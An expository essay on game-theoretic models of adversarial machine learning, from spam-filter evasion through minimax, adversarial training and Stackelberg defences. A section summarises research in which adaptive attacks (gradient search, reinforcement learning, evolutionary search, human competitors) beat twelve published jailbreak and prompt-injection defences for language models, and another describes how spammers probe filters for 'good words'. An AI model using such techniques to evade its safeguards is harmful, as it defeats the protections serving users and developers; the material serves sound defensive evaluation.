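# Robust learning against adversaries who adapt to the defence: what zero-sum and Stackelberg models cover and what they leave out

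## The learner, the adversary and the game between them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning systems that somebody is trying to defeat. A spam filter sorts new messages by a rule learnt from old ones. Banks screen card payments in much the same way, and AI developers train language models to refuse certain requests. In each case, some people profit when the system makes a mistake, and they can change what they send until it does. Researchers call the side that chooses and updates the filter or safeguard the defender, and the side that chooses the inputs the attacker. The literature usually refers to the defender as "she" and the attacker as "he". Most of the theory describes their contest as a game in the mathematical sense, with players, moves and payoffs. Researchers disagree about which game it is and how much of a real attacker's behaviour it captures.

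### Why an adversary breaks ordinary learning

A learning algorithm generalises from examples. Given old messages labelled as spam or legitimate, it finds a rule that separates the two, and the rule then sorts unlabelled messages. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, attribute the success of this method to one condition, that the old and future data have identical properties. Statisticians call such data "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d., meaning that every message is a separate draw from one unchanging source. Under this condition, a rule that does well on a large sample of old messages will usually do about as well on new ones.

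An attacker violates the condition because what he sends depends on the rule. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, give the example of fraudsters who learn that one huge transaction attracts attention and switch to several smaller ones. The bank's records of past fraud are then a poor guide to future fraud.

Data also change without an adversary. People write about different things from one year to the next, and some algorithms can follow this kind of drift. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) explained that these algorithms do not solve the adversarial problem because they let the data change over time but not as a function of the classifier. A defender who improves her spam filter also changes the spam she will receive later, because spammers adapt to the filter.

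### Spam and the adversary-aware filter

Early spam filters worked well until spammers began inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Filter makers caught those tricks, and spammers found others. Researchers were slow to account for this adaptation in their methods. Fawcett observed in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that they generally treated spam detection as a static text-classification problem.

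Some work on fooling a learner predates the paper by Dalvi and colleagues. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces it back to Kearns and Li in 1988. But Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest as a game, and most later work has kept that framework.

Their game has two players, Classifier and Adversary. Adversary may alter spam but nobody else's mail. Each alteration has a price, and he earns a fixed sum for every spam message that gets through, so he disguises a message only when the cheapest disguise costs less than he would gain. (A spammer who rewrote his advertisement until it no longer sold anything would be paying too much.)

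Classifier starts out with naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the day. The filter gives each word a score, which is the logarithm of how much more often the word turns up in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Innocent words have negative scores. Finding the best disguise is then a kind of accounting: Adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that pulls the total below the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues gave an algorithm for this and then worked out Classifier's reply. When a message x′ arrives, the new filter no longer relies on how often spammers write x′ in the first place. It adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that would end up as x′:

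P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that Adversary would send as x′.

A message that is padded with innocent words and scores just below the threshold now counts as suspicious, because much disguised spam would score there.

The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When Adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When Adversary instead replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

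The recovery from 481 to 93 depends heavily on what each side knows. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that both players know all of each other's costs and payoffs, and that Adversary knows the original filter exactly but believes Classifier is unaware of him. Adversary therefore responds to a filter that Classifier no longer uses. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, objected to this combination of assumptions and thought it remained to be seen whether the method would work against an imperfect but tenacious spammer.

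Dalvi and colleagues did study repeated play. In each round, Adversary fitted a new naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions and disguised his spam against that model, and Classifier adjusted in turn. The adversary-aware filter beat the plain one in every round, but play never settled, and the filter's performance swung between two levels. The innocent words that Adversary relied on in one round appeared so often in spam that the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. He then dropped them, and once they had disappeared from spam, they worked as a disguise again.

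### Two message types and some vocabulary

A small game is enough to introduce the terms. A defender receives two types of message, A and B, and can closely screen only one of them. The attacker sends one harmful message of either type. If the defender is screening that type, the attack fails and neither side gains or loses anything. If she is screening the other type, the attack succeeds, and she loses 4 if the message is type A and 2 if it is type B. This is a simple version of the security games that Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) analysed for airport police and air marshals in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. In those games, the defender has too few resources to cover every target, and covering a target always helps her and hurts the attacker.

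A strategy is a player's way of choosing a move. "Always screen A" is a strategy, and so is "toss a coin". In a mixed strategy, the player chooses at random with stated probabilities. Here the probability p that the defender screens A completely describes her mixed strategy. An attack on A gets through with probability 1 − p, and an attack on B with probability p.

In the zero-sum version, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Each cell below gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

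| Zero-sum version | Attacker sends A | Attacker sends B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender screens A | 0, 0 | −2, 2 |
| Defender screens B | −4, 4 | 0, 0 |

In the general-sum version, the defender's payoffs stay the same, but the attacker gains 1 from a successful attack on A and 3 from one on B. For example, A could be messages carrying destructive software, which is expensive for the defender to clean up but earns the attacker little. B could be advertisements for a fake pharmacy, which are only a nuisance to the defender but provide the attacker's income.

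| General-sum version | Attacker sends A | Attacker sends B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender screens A | 0, 0 | −2, 3 |
| Defender screens B | −4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the move that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does. Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin, so that p is one half. In the zero-sum version, the attacker expects 2 from sending A and 1 from sending B, so his best response is A. In the general-sum version, he expects 0.5 from A and 1.5 from B, so the same defence leads him to send B.

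A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so that neither player can gain by changing alone. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium in either table. If the defender always screens A, the attacker sends B; she would then rather screen B, and he would rather send A. Dalvi and colleagues saw the same kind of circling in their repeated game. Both versions do have equilibria once the players may randomise, but finding one is harder in realistic problems. Dalvi and colleagues judged it generally intractable for their spam game, since the number of possible classifiers grows doubly exponentially with the number of features, and they had the players respond to each other in turn instead.

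Researchers disagree about how much it matters that the attacker's and defender's payoffs need not be opposite. A zero-sum attacker gains from any mistake the defender makes. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, consider this assumption needlessly pessimistic. Someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic gains more from turning "stop" into "yield" than from turning "no left turn" into "right turn only", and a seller on an online market wants his product to look better, never worse. A defender who knows the attacker's incentives can leave some errors unguarded. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, gives the distinction less weight. He grants that maximising the defender's error is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, but holds that it has been an effective one. He makes this point about strategic classification, the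 study of people, such as college applicants, who spend money or effort changing their features to get a better decision. He regards nearly all the common models in that field as mathematically identical to those of adversarial learning.

People also use the labels rather loosely. In the spam experiments, when a message got through, Adversary gained 20, minus a penalty for the changes he had made, and Classifier lost 1, so the game was plainly general-sum. Yet *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Dasgupta and Collins, 2019) lists the paper under zero-sum games.

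The tables don't show who moves first. The players may choose simultaneously, or they may play a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy that the other, the follower, sees before choosing. Dasgupta and Collins cast the learner as leader because she usually publishes her classifier and the attacker can study it. Zhou and colleagues also describe models in which the attacker leads and the defender improves her classifier after watching him. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that a simultaneous game may be the better description when the attacker has no good way to observe the defence, for instance when the officers are undercover.

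### What makes a game fixed

In a fixed-game model, the modeller decides in advance the payoffs, the available moves, the order of play and what each side knows, and never changes them. Specifying the order of play and what each player can see turns either table above into such a model.

In a fixed repeated game, the players can change their moves from round to round, but the payoffs for each combination of moves stay the same. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games*, describe learning from repeated play of a fixed zero-sum game as a classic problem, and then let the payoffs change from round to round. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, object that most of the literature on learning in games assumes an unchanging game, which is unrealistic for applications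 such as internet routing and advertising auctions. Their own model lets the payoffs vary but keeps the set of strategies fixed. This is a real restriction for spam, because much of a spammer's skill lies in thinking of moves that nobody had listed.

The assumption about what each side knows is probably the weakest of the four. Models usually assume common knowledge, meaning that both players know all the payoffs, know that the other knows them, and so on. Korzhyk and colleagues call this "at best an approximation of the truth", and Rios Insua and colleagues think it doubtful in security, where adversaries try to conceal things. One standard remedy is the Bayesian game, in which the defender does not know which type of attacker she faces but assigns a probability to each. This relaxes the assumption without removing it, since the modeller must still specify the types and their probabilities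 beforehand.

### How real attackers depart from the model

A real attacker differs from the attacker in a fixed game in at least three ways: he changes over time, learns the defence by probing it, and may have mistaken beliefs about it.

The theory can handle some change over time. A spammer who alternates between two known tricks is still playing the same game repeatedly. But when filters learnt that "Viagra" mostly occurs in spam, spammers started to write "vi@gra", a new move that a payoff table drawn up the week before would not have included.

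Probing changes what the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack he knows everything about the system, in a black-box attack he knows little or nothing beyond the answers to his queries, and gray-box attacks lie in between. Most fixed-game models hold his knowledge constant, but a spammer with an account on the mail service he is attacking can learn more by querying its filter. In Lowd and Meek's method, he changes a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time, sending each version to the filter, until he has a message that is only just blocked. He then adds dictionary words to that message one at a time and records each word that gets it through as a "good word".

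Lowd and Meek measured how much this helps a spammer, using filters trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. They counted the words a spammer had to add to get half of the currently blocked spam through. Against a maximum entropy filter, a common type of text classifier, a spammer who guessed good words from public collections of text needed 149. He needed 20 after sending about 4,300 test messages, and 9 after sending about 69,000 with a more careful version of the procedure.

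The only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. The simpler probing attack cut the spam blocked by 63 per cent for the naive Bayes filter and by almost 100 per cent for the maximum entropy filter. After retraining on a batch of the doctored messages, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. But the spammer in this test did not probe the retrained filters. The remedy relies on defenders retraining faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" they can do.

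An attacker who misunderstands the defence can weaken his own attack. Lowd and Meek also tried the crudest attack, adding random dictionary words in the hope that ordinary English would look innocent. This made the messages look more like spam, because so many spammers had already padded their mail with random words that a random word had become, on average, a bad sign. Other attackers use much simpler methods than theory allows. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake web pages that steal passwords), in which the researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. An equilibrium strategy assumes that the opponent plays optimally, and Dalvi and colleagues had already warned that when he does not, standard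 game theory "gives no guidance on how to play".

Researchers have responded to this in four main ways. Some test defences against a worst-case attacker who has full knowledge, and Vassilev and colleagues give such testing as the main reason for studying white-box attacks. Korzhyk and colleagues, with others who build patrol schedules for airports and flights, have the defender commit to a mixed strategy and predict how an attacker who has observed it will respond. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, treat both sides as learners and train an attacking and a defending language model together, each adapting to the other. Rios Insua and colleagues propose that the defender assign probabilities to what the attacker wants and believes, and choose her defence accordingly.

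## Assuming the attacker knows the defence: the zero-sum model

The most cautious model of an attacker assumes that he knows everything about the defence and aims to do as much damage as possible. The assumption that he knows the defence comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy got hold of everything except the key. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". Kerckhoffs's rule makes practical sense because an army that loses a key can issue a new one overnight, but it can't easily replace a whole cipher system.

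*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. Under its rules, a defender may keep a secret only if she can easily replace it and the attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, provided the defence still works when the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output does not qualify, because the attacker can find it by subtracting the output he expected from the one he got.

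### The case for the worst case

Kerckhoffs's principle leads to the rule that a defence should be judged by how it does against the strongest attacker who knows its design. Carlini and colleagues argue for this rule on the grounds that a defender wants to know that no attack works, and she learns little about that from attacks tuned against other systems. Those attacks may fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. For example, many attacks search for inputs that fool the model by following its gradient, which measures how small changes to the input affect the error. Some defences only distort the gradient, so these attacks fail even though the inputs that fool the model still exist.

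Random testing doesn't help much either. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attacker searches for that input.

The rule also means that the defender needn't find out how much her actual attackers know, because a defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows less. The reverse is not true. If she also assumes that attackers want whatever hurts her most, she needn't find out what they want. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They discourage citing as a precedent an earlier test of this kind, which Carlini and Wagner ran only to show that some defences failed even against such an attacker.

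### The minimax theorem

An attacker who wants whatever hurts the defender most is playing a zero-sum game, and for these games there is an exact answer to how well she can do. Write L(i, j) for her loss when she makes move i and he makes move j. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every such game with finitely many moves has a single number v, the minimax value, with two properties:

- The defender has a mixed strategy x*, choosing move i with probability x*ᵢ, such that Σᵢ x*ᵢ L(i, j) ≤ v for every attacker move j.
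- The attacker has a mixed strategy y* such that Σⱼ y*ⱼ L(i, j) ≥ v for every defender move i.

She can therefore hold her expected loss to v, and against y* she can't get it any lower. *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (Etessami, 2026) points out that the loss she can guarantee obviously can't be smaller than the loss he can force. It is far from obvious that the two should be equal. *Zero Sum Games and the MinMax Theorem* (Roth, 2017) reports that Borel proved they were equal for games with five moves per player and thought this was false for larger games.

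Roth's interpretation is the useful one for security: a player in a zero-sum game loses nothing by announcing her mixed strategy first, even though her opponent can then respond to it. This is another form of Kerckhoffs's principle. The attacker may know the probabilities, which correspond to a cipher's design, as long as he doesn't know the result of the random draw, which corresponds to the key.

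The zero-sum message game from the previous section shows how to find v. If the defender screens type A with probability p, her expected losses are:

- 4(1 − p) if he sends A
- 2p if he sends B

Screening A more often makes A safer and B more dangerous. The attacker will choose whichever is worse for the defender, so she minimises the larger of the two losses by making them equal. Setting 4(1 − p) = 2p gives p = 2/3, and both losses are then 4/3.

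To check that she can't do better, suppose the attacker sends A with probability q. She loses 2(1 − q) on average if she screens A and 4q if she screens B. At q = 1/3 both equal 4/3, so she can't get her average loss below 4/3 against this mixture. He mostly sends the less damaging type because she is mostly screening the other one. A defender who always screened A would lose 2 every round once he noticed, and one who always screened B would lose 4.

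Real problems have more moves, so finding x* means solving a linear programme (minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints) rather than equating two lines. Etessami notes that good algorithms exist for this.

### Why the bound holds in every round

So far we have not assumed that the attacker is sensible or that he plays only once. Suppose the defender makes a fresh draw with p = 2/3 in every round. For any round, let h be everything that has gone into the attacker's thinking by then, including his earlier probes, their results and any conclusions he drew from them, right or wrong. He then sends A with some probability q(h), which may be based on careful analysis or on superstition.

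The defender's draw doesn't depend on his choice. If he sends A, it gets through with probability 1/3 and costs 4; if he sends B, it gets through with probability 2/3 and costs 2. Her expected loss in this round, given h, is therefore

q(h) × 4 × 1/3 + (1 − q(h)) × 2 × 2/3 = 4/3.

Her expected loss does not depend on the history. His knowledge and his mistakes can affect it only through q(h), and it is the same for every value of q(h). Over 300 rounds she expects to lose 400 in total, whatever sequence he plays. This is an average, since she loses 0, 2 or 4 in any single round.

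The same argument holds for larger games. If the defender plays x*, she loses at most v against each of the attacker's moves, so she also loses at most v against any mixture of them, whatever his reasons for choosing it. She may lose less than v against some moves, so a confused attacker can leave her better off than the bound. Etessami asks his students whether they would still play this strategy if they were convinced their opponent was an idiot.

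The calculation doesn't use the attacker's payoffs, so the mixture p = 2/3 also caps the defender's loss at 4/3 in the general-sum version, where the attacker earns more from advertising a fake pharmacy than from destructive software. The zero-sum assumption is needed only to show that the defender can't do better. She sometimes can if she knows the attacker's incentives and they aren't the exact opposite of hers.

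The calculation does rest on four conditions, and real systems can violate any of them.

The list of attacker moves must be complete. Suppose the attacker discovers a message type C that neither kind of screening catches, and the defender loses 3 whenever he sends it. He sends C every time, so she loses 3 a round, and 4/3 is no longer an upper limit on her average loss.

The defender's loss values must be correct. If a successful A really causes a loss of 8, she loses 8/3 a round on average to an attacker who always sends A. Had she known the true loss, she would have screened A four times in five and lost an average of 1.6 a round.

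The defender must keep her draw hidden until the attacker has moved. If he can see which type she is screening, he sends the other. She then loses 2 with probability 2/3 and 4 with probability 1/3, so her average loss is 8/3, twice the bound.

The rounds must also not affect one another. If one round changes the moves or losses in later rounds, a bound on each round separately may not limit the total damage.

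### Adversarial training

Image classifiers have too many possible inputs to list in a table, but the same reasoning underlies the standard way of hardening them. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misclassifies it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem as

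min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an image, y is its correct label, and E is the average over images of the kind the model will be used on. L is the loss, which is large when the model gets the label wrong. S is the set of alterations δ that the attacker may make, typically all those that change each pixel by at most some small amount.

The inner maximum is the attacker's best response, the permitted alteration of each image that most increases the model's loss. The outer minimum is training, in which the defender looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. Adversarial training alternates between the two. For each batch, the program searches for the image alterations that most increase the current model's loss, then trains the model on the altered images with their correct labels. If the final worst-case loss is close to zero,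 practically no alteration in S fools the model, including those nobody has thought of yet.

Unlike the message game, this problem can't be solved exactly by any known computation. The search for the worst alteration raises the loss step by step and may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached were nearly all the same height. They took this as evidence that no other attack using gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated higher peaks could exist. Their best model for handwritten digits classified over 89 per cent of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the figure was 46 per cent.

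So even a successful worst-case defence can be wrong more than half the time under attack. But five years later, Dbouk and Shanbhag's *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) still called adversarial training the strongest defence that had held up over time.

### One model or a random choice of models

In the formula above, the defender chooses θ first and the attacker responds to it. Going first is no disadvantage in a zero-sum game if the defender can randomise, but a single trained network gives the same answer to the same input every time. Using one is like always screening A, where the defender loses 2 a round instead of the 4/3 possible with randomising.

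*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Half the data points are at 0 on a line and belong to the negative class. The rest belong to the positive class, half of them at −1 and half at +1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers, f₁, which labels everything to the left of −1/2 positive, and f₂, which labels everything to the right of +1/2 positive.

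If she deploys f₁, the attacker moves the negative points to −1 and the positive points to 0, and every answer is wrong. The same happens with f₂, except that he moves the negative points to 1. If she instead tosses a coin for each input to choose between f₁ and f₂, the attacker can still get every positive point misclassified by moving it to 0. But he has to move each negative point left or right before he knows which classifier will judge it, and he guesses wrong half the time. The error rate falls from 1 to 3/4.

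The attacker faces the same difficulty if he moves first. If he always moves the negative points to the right, the defender picks f₁ and her error rate drops to 1/2. If he tosses a coin too, her error rate returns to 3/4 whatever she does. Meunier and colleagues proved that, quite generally for adversarial examples, the value is the same whoever moves first once both sides may randomise, although the defender may only be able to approach it.

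Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, had already shown that no equilibrium exists without randomisation if the attacker has even a slight reason to avoid pointless alterations. They also proved that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. To test this, they trained a second network on attacks against the first and chose between the two at random. On CIFAR-10, the mixture classified 55 per cent of images correctly under a strong attack adapted to randomised models, compared with 42 per cent for ordinary adversarial training.

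The improvement came from a weakness in the attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that the adapted attack used the average of the two networks' losses. For simple linear classifiers, they proved that this amounts to attacking a blended classifier that may not be in the mixture. The resulting alteration can fail to fool either member, even when an alteration aimed at one of them would have worked half the time. They wrote an attack that targets the members in turn. In one of their comparisons, the mixture's accuracy fell from 61.1 per cent under the old attack to 40.7 per cent under the new one, compared with 45.7 per cent for the single adversarially trained network. The same reversal appeared on all four image collections they tried, and using the first network alone was always best.

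None of this contradicts the theorem, because Pinot and colleagues proved that some better mixture exists, not that it is easy to find. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives conditions under which random mixtures of classifiers help, but describes strong and practical randomised defences as still elusive.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, go further and argue that randomness can be a liability. Their attacker needs only one success and can submit the same input repeatedly. If a randomised model classifies that input correctly with probability r < 1, the probability that it does so N times in a row is rᴺ, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. A deterministic model gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting an input it has classified correctly doesn't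 help the attacker.

Suppose the message game ends at the attacker's first success, as it might if he wanted only one password. A defender who always screens A loses 2, because he sends B and succeeds at once. If she screens A with probability 2/3 and he keeps sending A, he has a 5/9 chance of succeeding within two tries, so her expected loss is 20/9, or about 2.2. With unlimited tries, it rises to 4. Screening A with probability 2/3 is the minimax strategy for a single round, but here it is worse than always screening A, because the rounds are no longer separate.

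Lucas and colleagues also took three published randomised defences and fixed the random numbers in advance, to see how much protection the randomness had provided. For two, this made little or no difference under attack in the settings their inventors had used. The third adds noise to an image and then removes it with a second model. Its accuracy fell from 88 to 67 per cent with one fixed noise pattern, but was 83 per cent when it alternated between two and matched the original with three. Most of the protection came from averaging or cleaning up the image.

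### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent test of Kerckhoffs's rule, examined 12 published defences of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as an email, to make the model act against the user. Most of the 12 defences had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero, usually in tests that used a fixed list of known attacks or an off-the-shelf attack program.

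Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack, all of which adapt to the defence by proposing an input, scoring the result and improving on it. The first follows gradients. The second uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking language model on its own successes and failures. The third is an evolutionary search in which a language model suggests the variations. The fourth uses human attackers, in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, they ran only the attacks they expected to work.

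| Kind of defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions mark off or restate the legitimate task, or forbid harmful answers | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | A separate detector flags suspicious text | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
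| Secret knowledge | A hidden check reveals whether the input has hijacked the model | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel beaten in every case |

The rates can't be compared across defences, because Nasr and colleagues used each defence's own benchmark where they could. The filtering figures are for one underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the search succeeded less often with some others. With GPT-5 Mini it succeeded in 47 per cent of cases against Spotlighting and 49 per cent against PIGuard, though they expected a bigger search budget to raise these figures.

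The old and new results for a single defence can differ greatly. MetaSecAlign had reported that the standard attacks in a benchmark for AI agents succeeded 2 per cent of the time, but the search succeeded 96 per cent of the time on tasks from the same benchmark. Secrecy made a rather small difference for MELON, which relies on a hidden prompt. An attacker who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and one who had read the paper and the code succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

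Human attackers did better than the automated search in the 29 scenarios that both attempted. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario, while at least one human competitor succeeded in every one. This comparison somewhat overstates the human advantage because it counts hundreds of people as a single attacker. The best individual who tried all 29 had a 75 per cent success rate.

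### Moves outside the model

The minimax guarantee covers only the moves on the list, and attackers are good at finding others, as spammers did when they wrote "vi@gra". The set S in adversarial training has the same weakness. Carlini and colleagues call the usual restriction to small pixel changes "highly limited" as a picture of real threats. Someone disguising malware can make changes of any size as long as the program still works.

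Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack counts as breaking a defence only if it stays within the threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. This is fair to the inventor, who promised nothing more, but it means that a defence can remain unbroken and still be of little use.

They defend small alterations as a first test. A model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, so the test can show that a defence is inadequate, but passing it doesn't show that the defence is adequate. The defender could also enlarge S, but this quickly becomes difficult. For a language model, a realistic S would contain every text an attacker could write, and nobody can search that set for its worst member. The results of Nasr and colleagues are consistent with this. Their search often failed where some competitor succeeded, so its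 success rate was not an upper limit on what an attacker could do.

A more promising response is to limit the attacker's moves. For example, a model can plan all its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so that injected instructions can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left out such defences because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. But these systems can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what the text says.

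### What the worst case costs

That drawback is an example of the other main objection, that preparing for the worst makes a system worse at its ordinary work. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, say that defences which watch for suspicious sequences of queries have to trade accuracy under attack against accuracy on normal inputs. Nasr and colleagues measured something similar for language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 per cent of the benchmark's tasks with no defence, but 39 per cent with either PIGuard or Protect AI. With PIGuard, the user therefore lost nearly half of the useful work, while the search's success rate fell only from 100 to 71 per cent. The prompting defences barely reduced the number of tasks this model completed, but they hardly protected it either.

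These detectors are not minimax strategies, and their designers could make them less sensitive, so the figures show only that protection can have serious drawbacks. The more basic objection is that a worst-case defender accepts drawbacks to guard against attackers who may not exist. Even Pinot and colleagues, who work within the zero-sum model, call its unrestricted attacker highly unrealistic for a self-driving car, because the attacker would have to be able to alter every image the camera might receive on any trip. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

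The reply is that researchers have tried milder assumptions many times, with bad results. Dbouk and Shanbhag recount that Athalye and colleagues broke most of the image-classifier defences of their day in 2018, and that Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more from leading conferences in 2020. Attackers later broke the randomised mixtures, and then the language-model defences. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues add that assessing the objection about lost accuracy also requires testing against an attacker who adapts properly, because otherwise a defender can't tell how much protection she is getting in return.

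As an argument about testing, this seems very hard to rebut, because researchers have repeatedly believed a defence worked after trying it against an attacker who was too weak. It is a less complete argument for designing every defence around the worst case. Most of the teams whose defences were broken in 2020 had already tested against adaptive attacks of their own, as had Pinot and colleagues, so a team can intend to assume the strongest attacker and still test against a weaker one. A defence can also fail the worst-case test and still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues themselves regard detectors as a useful, if limited, part of a larger defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers. How much detectors help depends on who is actually attacking, which the zero-sum model leaves out.

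## Committing first and predicting the response: the Stackelberg model

A defender who knows what her attacker wants can often do better than the minimax guarantee. She predicts how he would respond to each available defence, then deploys the one whose response harms her least. This makes her the leader of a Stackelberg game and him the follower.

### Why commit and predict

An attacker's aim can conflict with the defender's without being its exact opposite. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) gives the example of a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details and an email provider that wants to catch spam without blocking legitimate mail.

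The attacker can also often see the defence, or find out enough about it. Spammers send test messages, and terrorists can watch patrols. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) adds that keeping a classifier secret is not a robust answer, because information about it may leak and outsiders can often infer it from the decisions. Kerckhoffs made much the same point about ciphers. In the zero-sum model, the defender has to withstand the attacker's knowledge, but in the Stackelberg model that knowledge can help her, since an attacker who sees that one target is well guarded may go to another that matters less to her.

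Korzhyk and colleagues give a small game in which the leader gains a lot by committing first. The leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If they choose at the same time, she plays a, because it earns her 1 more than b whatever he does. His best response is c, so she gets 1. Suppose instead that she commits to tossing a fair coin between a and b, and he knows it. He then gets 1/2 on average from either c or d, and if he picks d, she gets 2.5 on average. She gains by committing to play b half the time, although she would never choose b without the commitment.

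She could instead play a Nash equilibrium strategy for the game in which neither side sees the other's choice. Brückner and Scheffer think this is risky for a spam filter. The strategy is the right choice only if the spammer also plays the equilibrium, if there is only one equilibrium, and if he knows nothing about the filter before he writes his messages. The last condition fails if the spammer probes the filter.

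### The two-level problem

Let x be the defender's strategy and a an attack. Write L(x, a) for her expected loss and U(x, a) for his expected gain. His best responses to x are

BR(x) = { a : U(x, a) ≥ U(x, a′) for every attack a′ },

and she solves

min over x of L(x, a), where a belongs to BR(x).

Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because the attacker's optimisation sits inside the defender's. Adversarial training has the same nested structure, but its inner player maximises the defender's loss, whereas the attacker in a Stackelberg model maximises his own gain.

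The general-sum message game shows the value of committing first. The attacker earns 1 from a successful type A message (destructive software) and 3 from a successful type B message (pharmacy advertisements), while the defender loses 4 and 2 respectively. If the defender screens A with probability p and B otherwise, the attacker expects 1 − p from sending A and 3p from sending B. These are equal at p = 1/4.

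When p is below 1/4, he prefers A and she loses 4(1 − p), which is more than 3. When p is above 1/4, he prefers B and she loses 2p. She therefore wants the lowest p that does not make him switch to A. At p = 1/4, she loses 1/2 if he sends B. Under the minimax strategy, p = 2/3, she loses 4/3 because she mostly screens for an attack that hardly interests him.

At exactly 1/4, however, he doesn't care which type he sends, and her loss is 1/2 if he picks B but 3 if he picks A. The formula above doesn't say which. Under optimistic tie-breaking, he picks whichever of his best responses suits her, so p = 1/4 is her best strategy and her loss is 1/2. Under pessimistic tie-breaking, he picks the one that hurts her most:

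min over x of [ max over a in BR(x) of L(x, a) ].

She must then screen A slightly more often, so that he strictly prefers B. At p = 0.26 she loses 0.52, and at p = 0.251 she loses 0.502. She can bring her loss as close to 1/2 as she likes but never to exactly 1/2, so no best strategy exists. Korzhyk and colleagues use the optimistic rule mainly to avoid this technicality, since a leader can generally break a tie in her own favour with a small change to her strategy.

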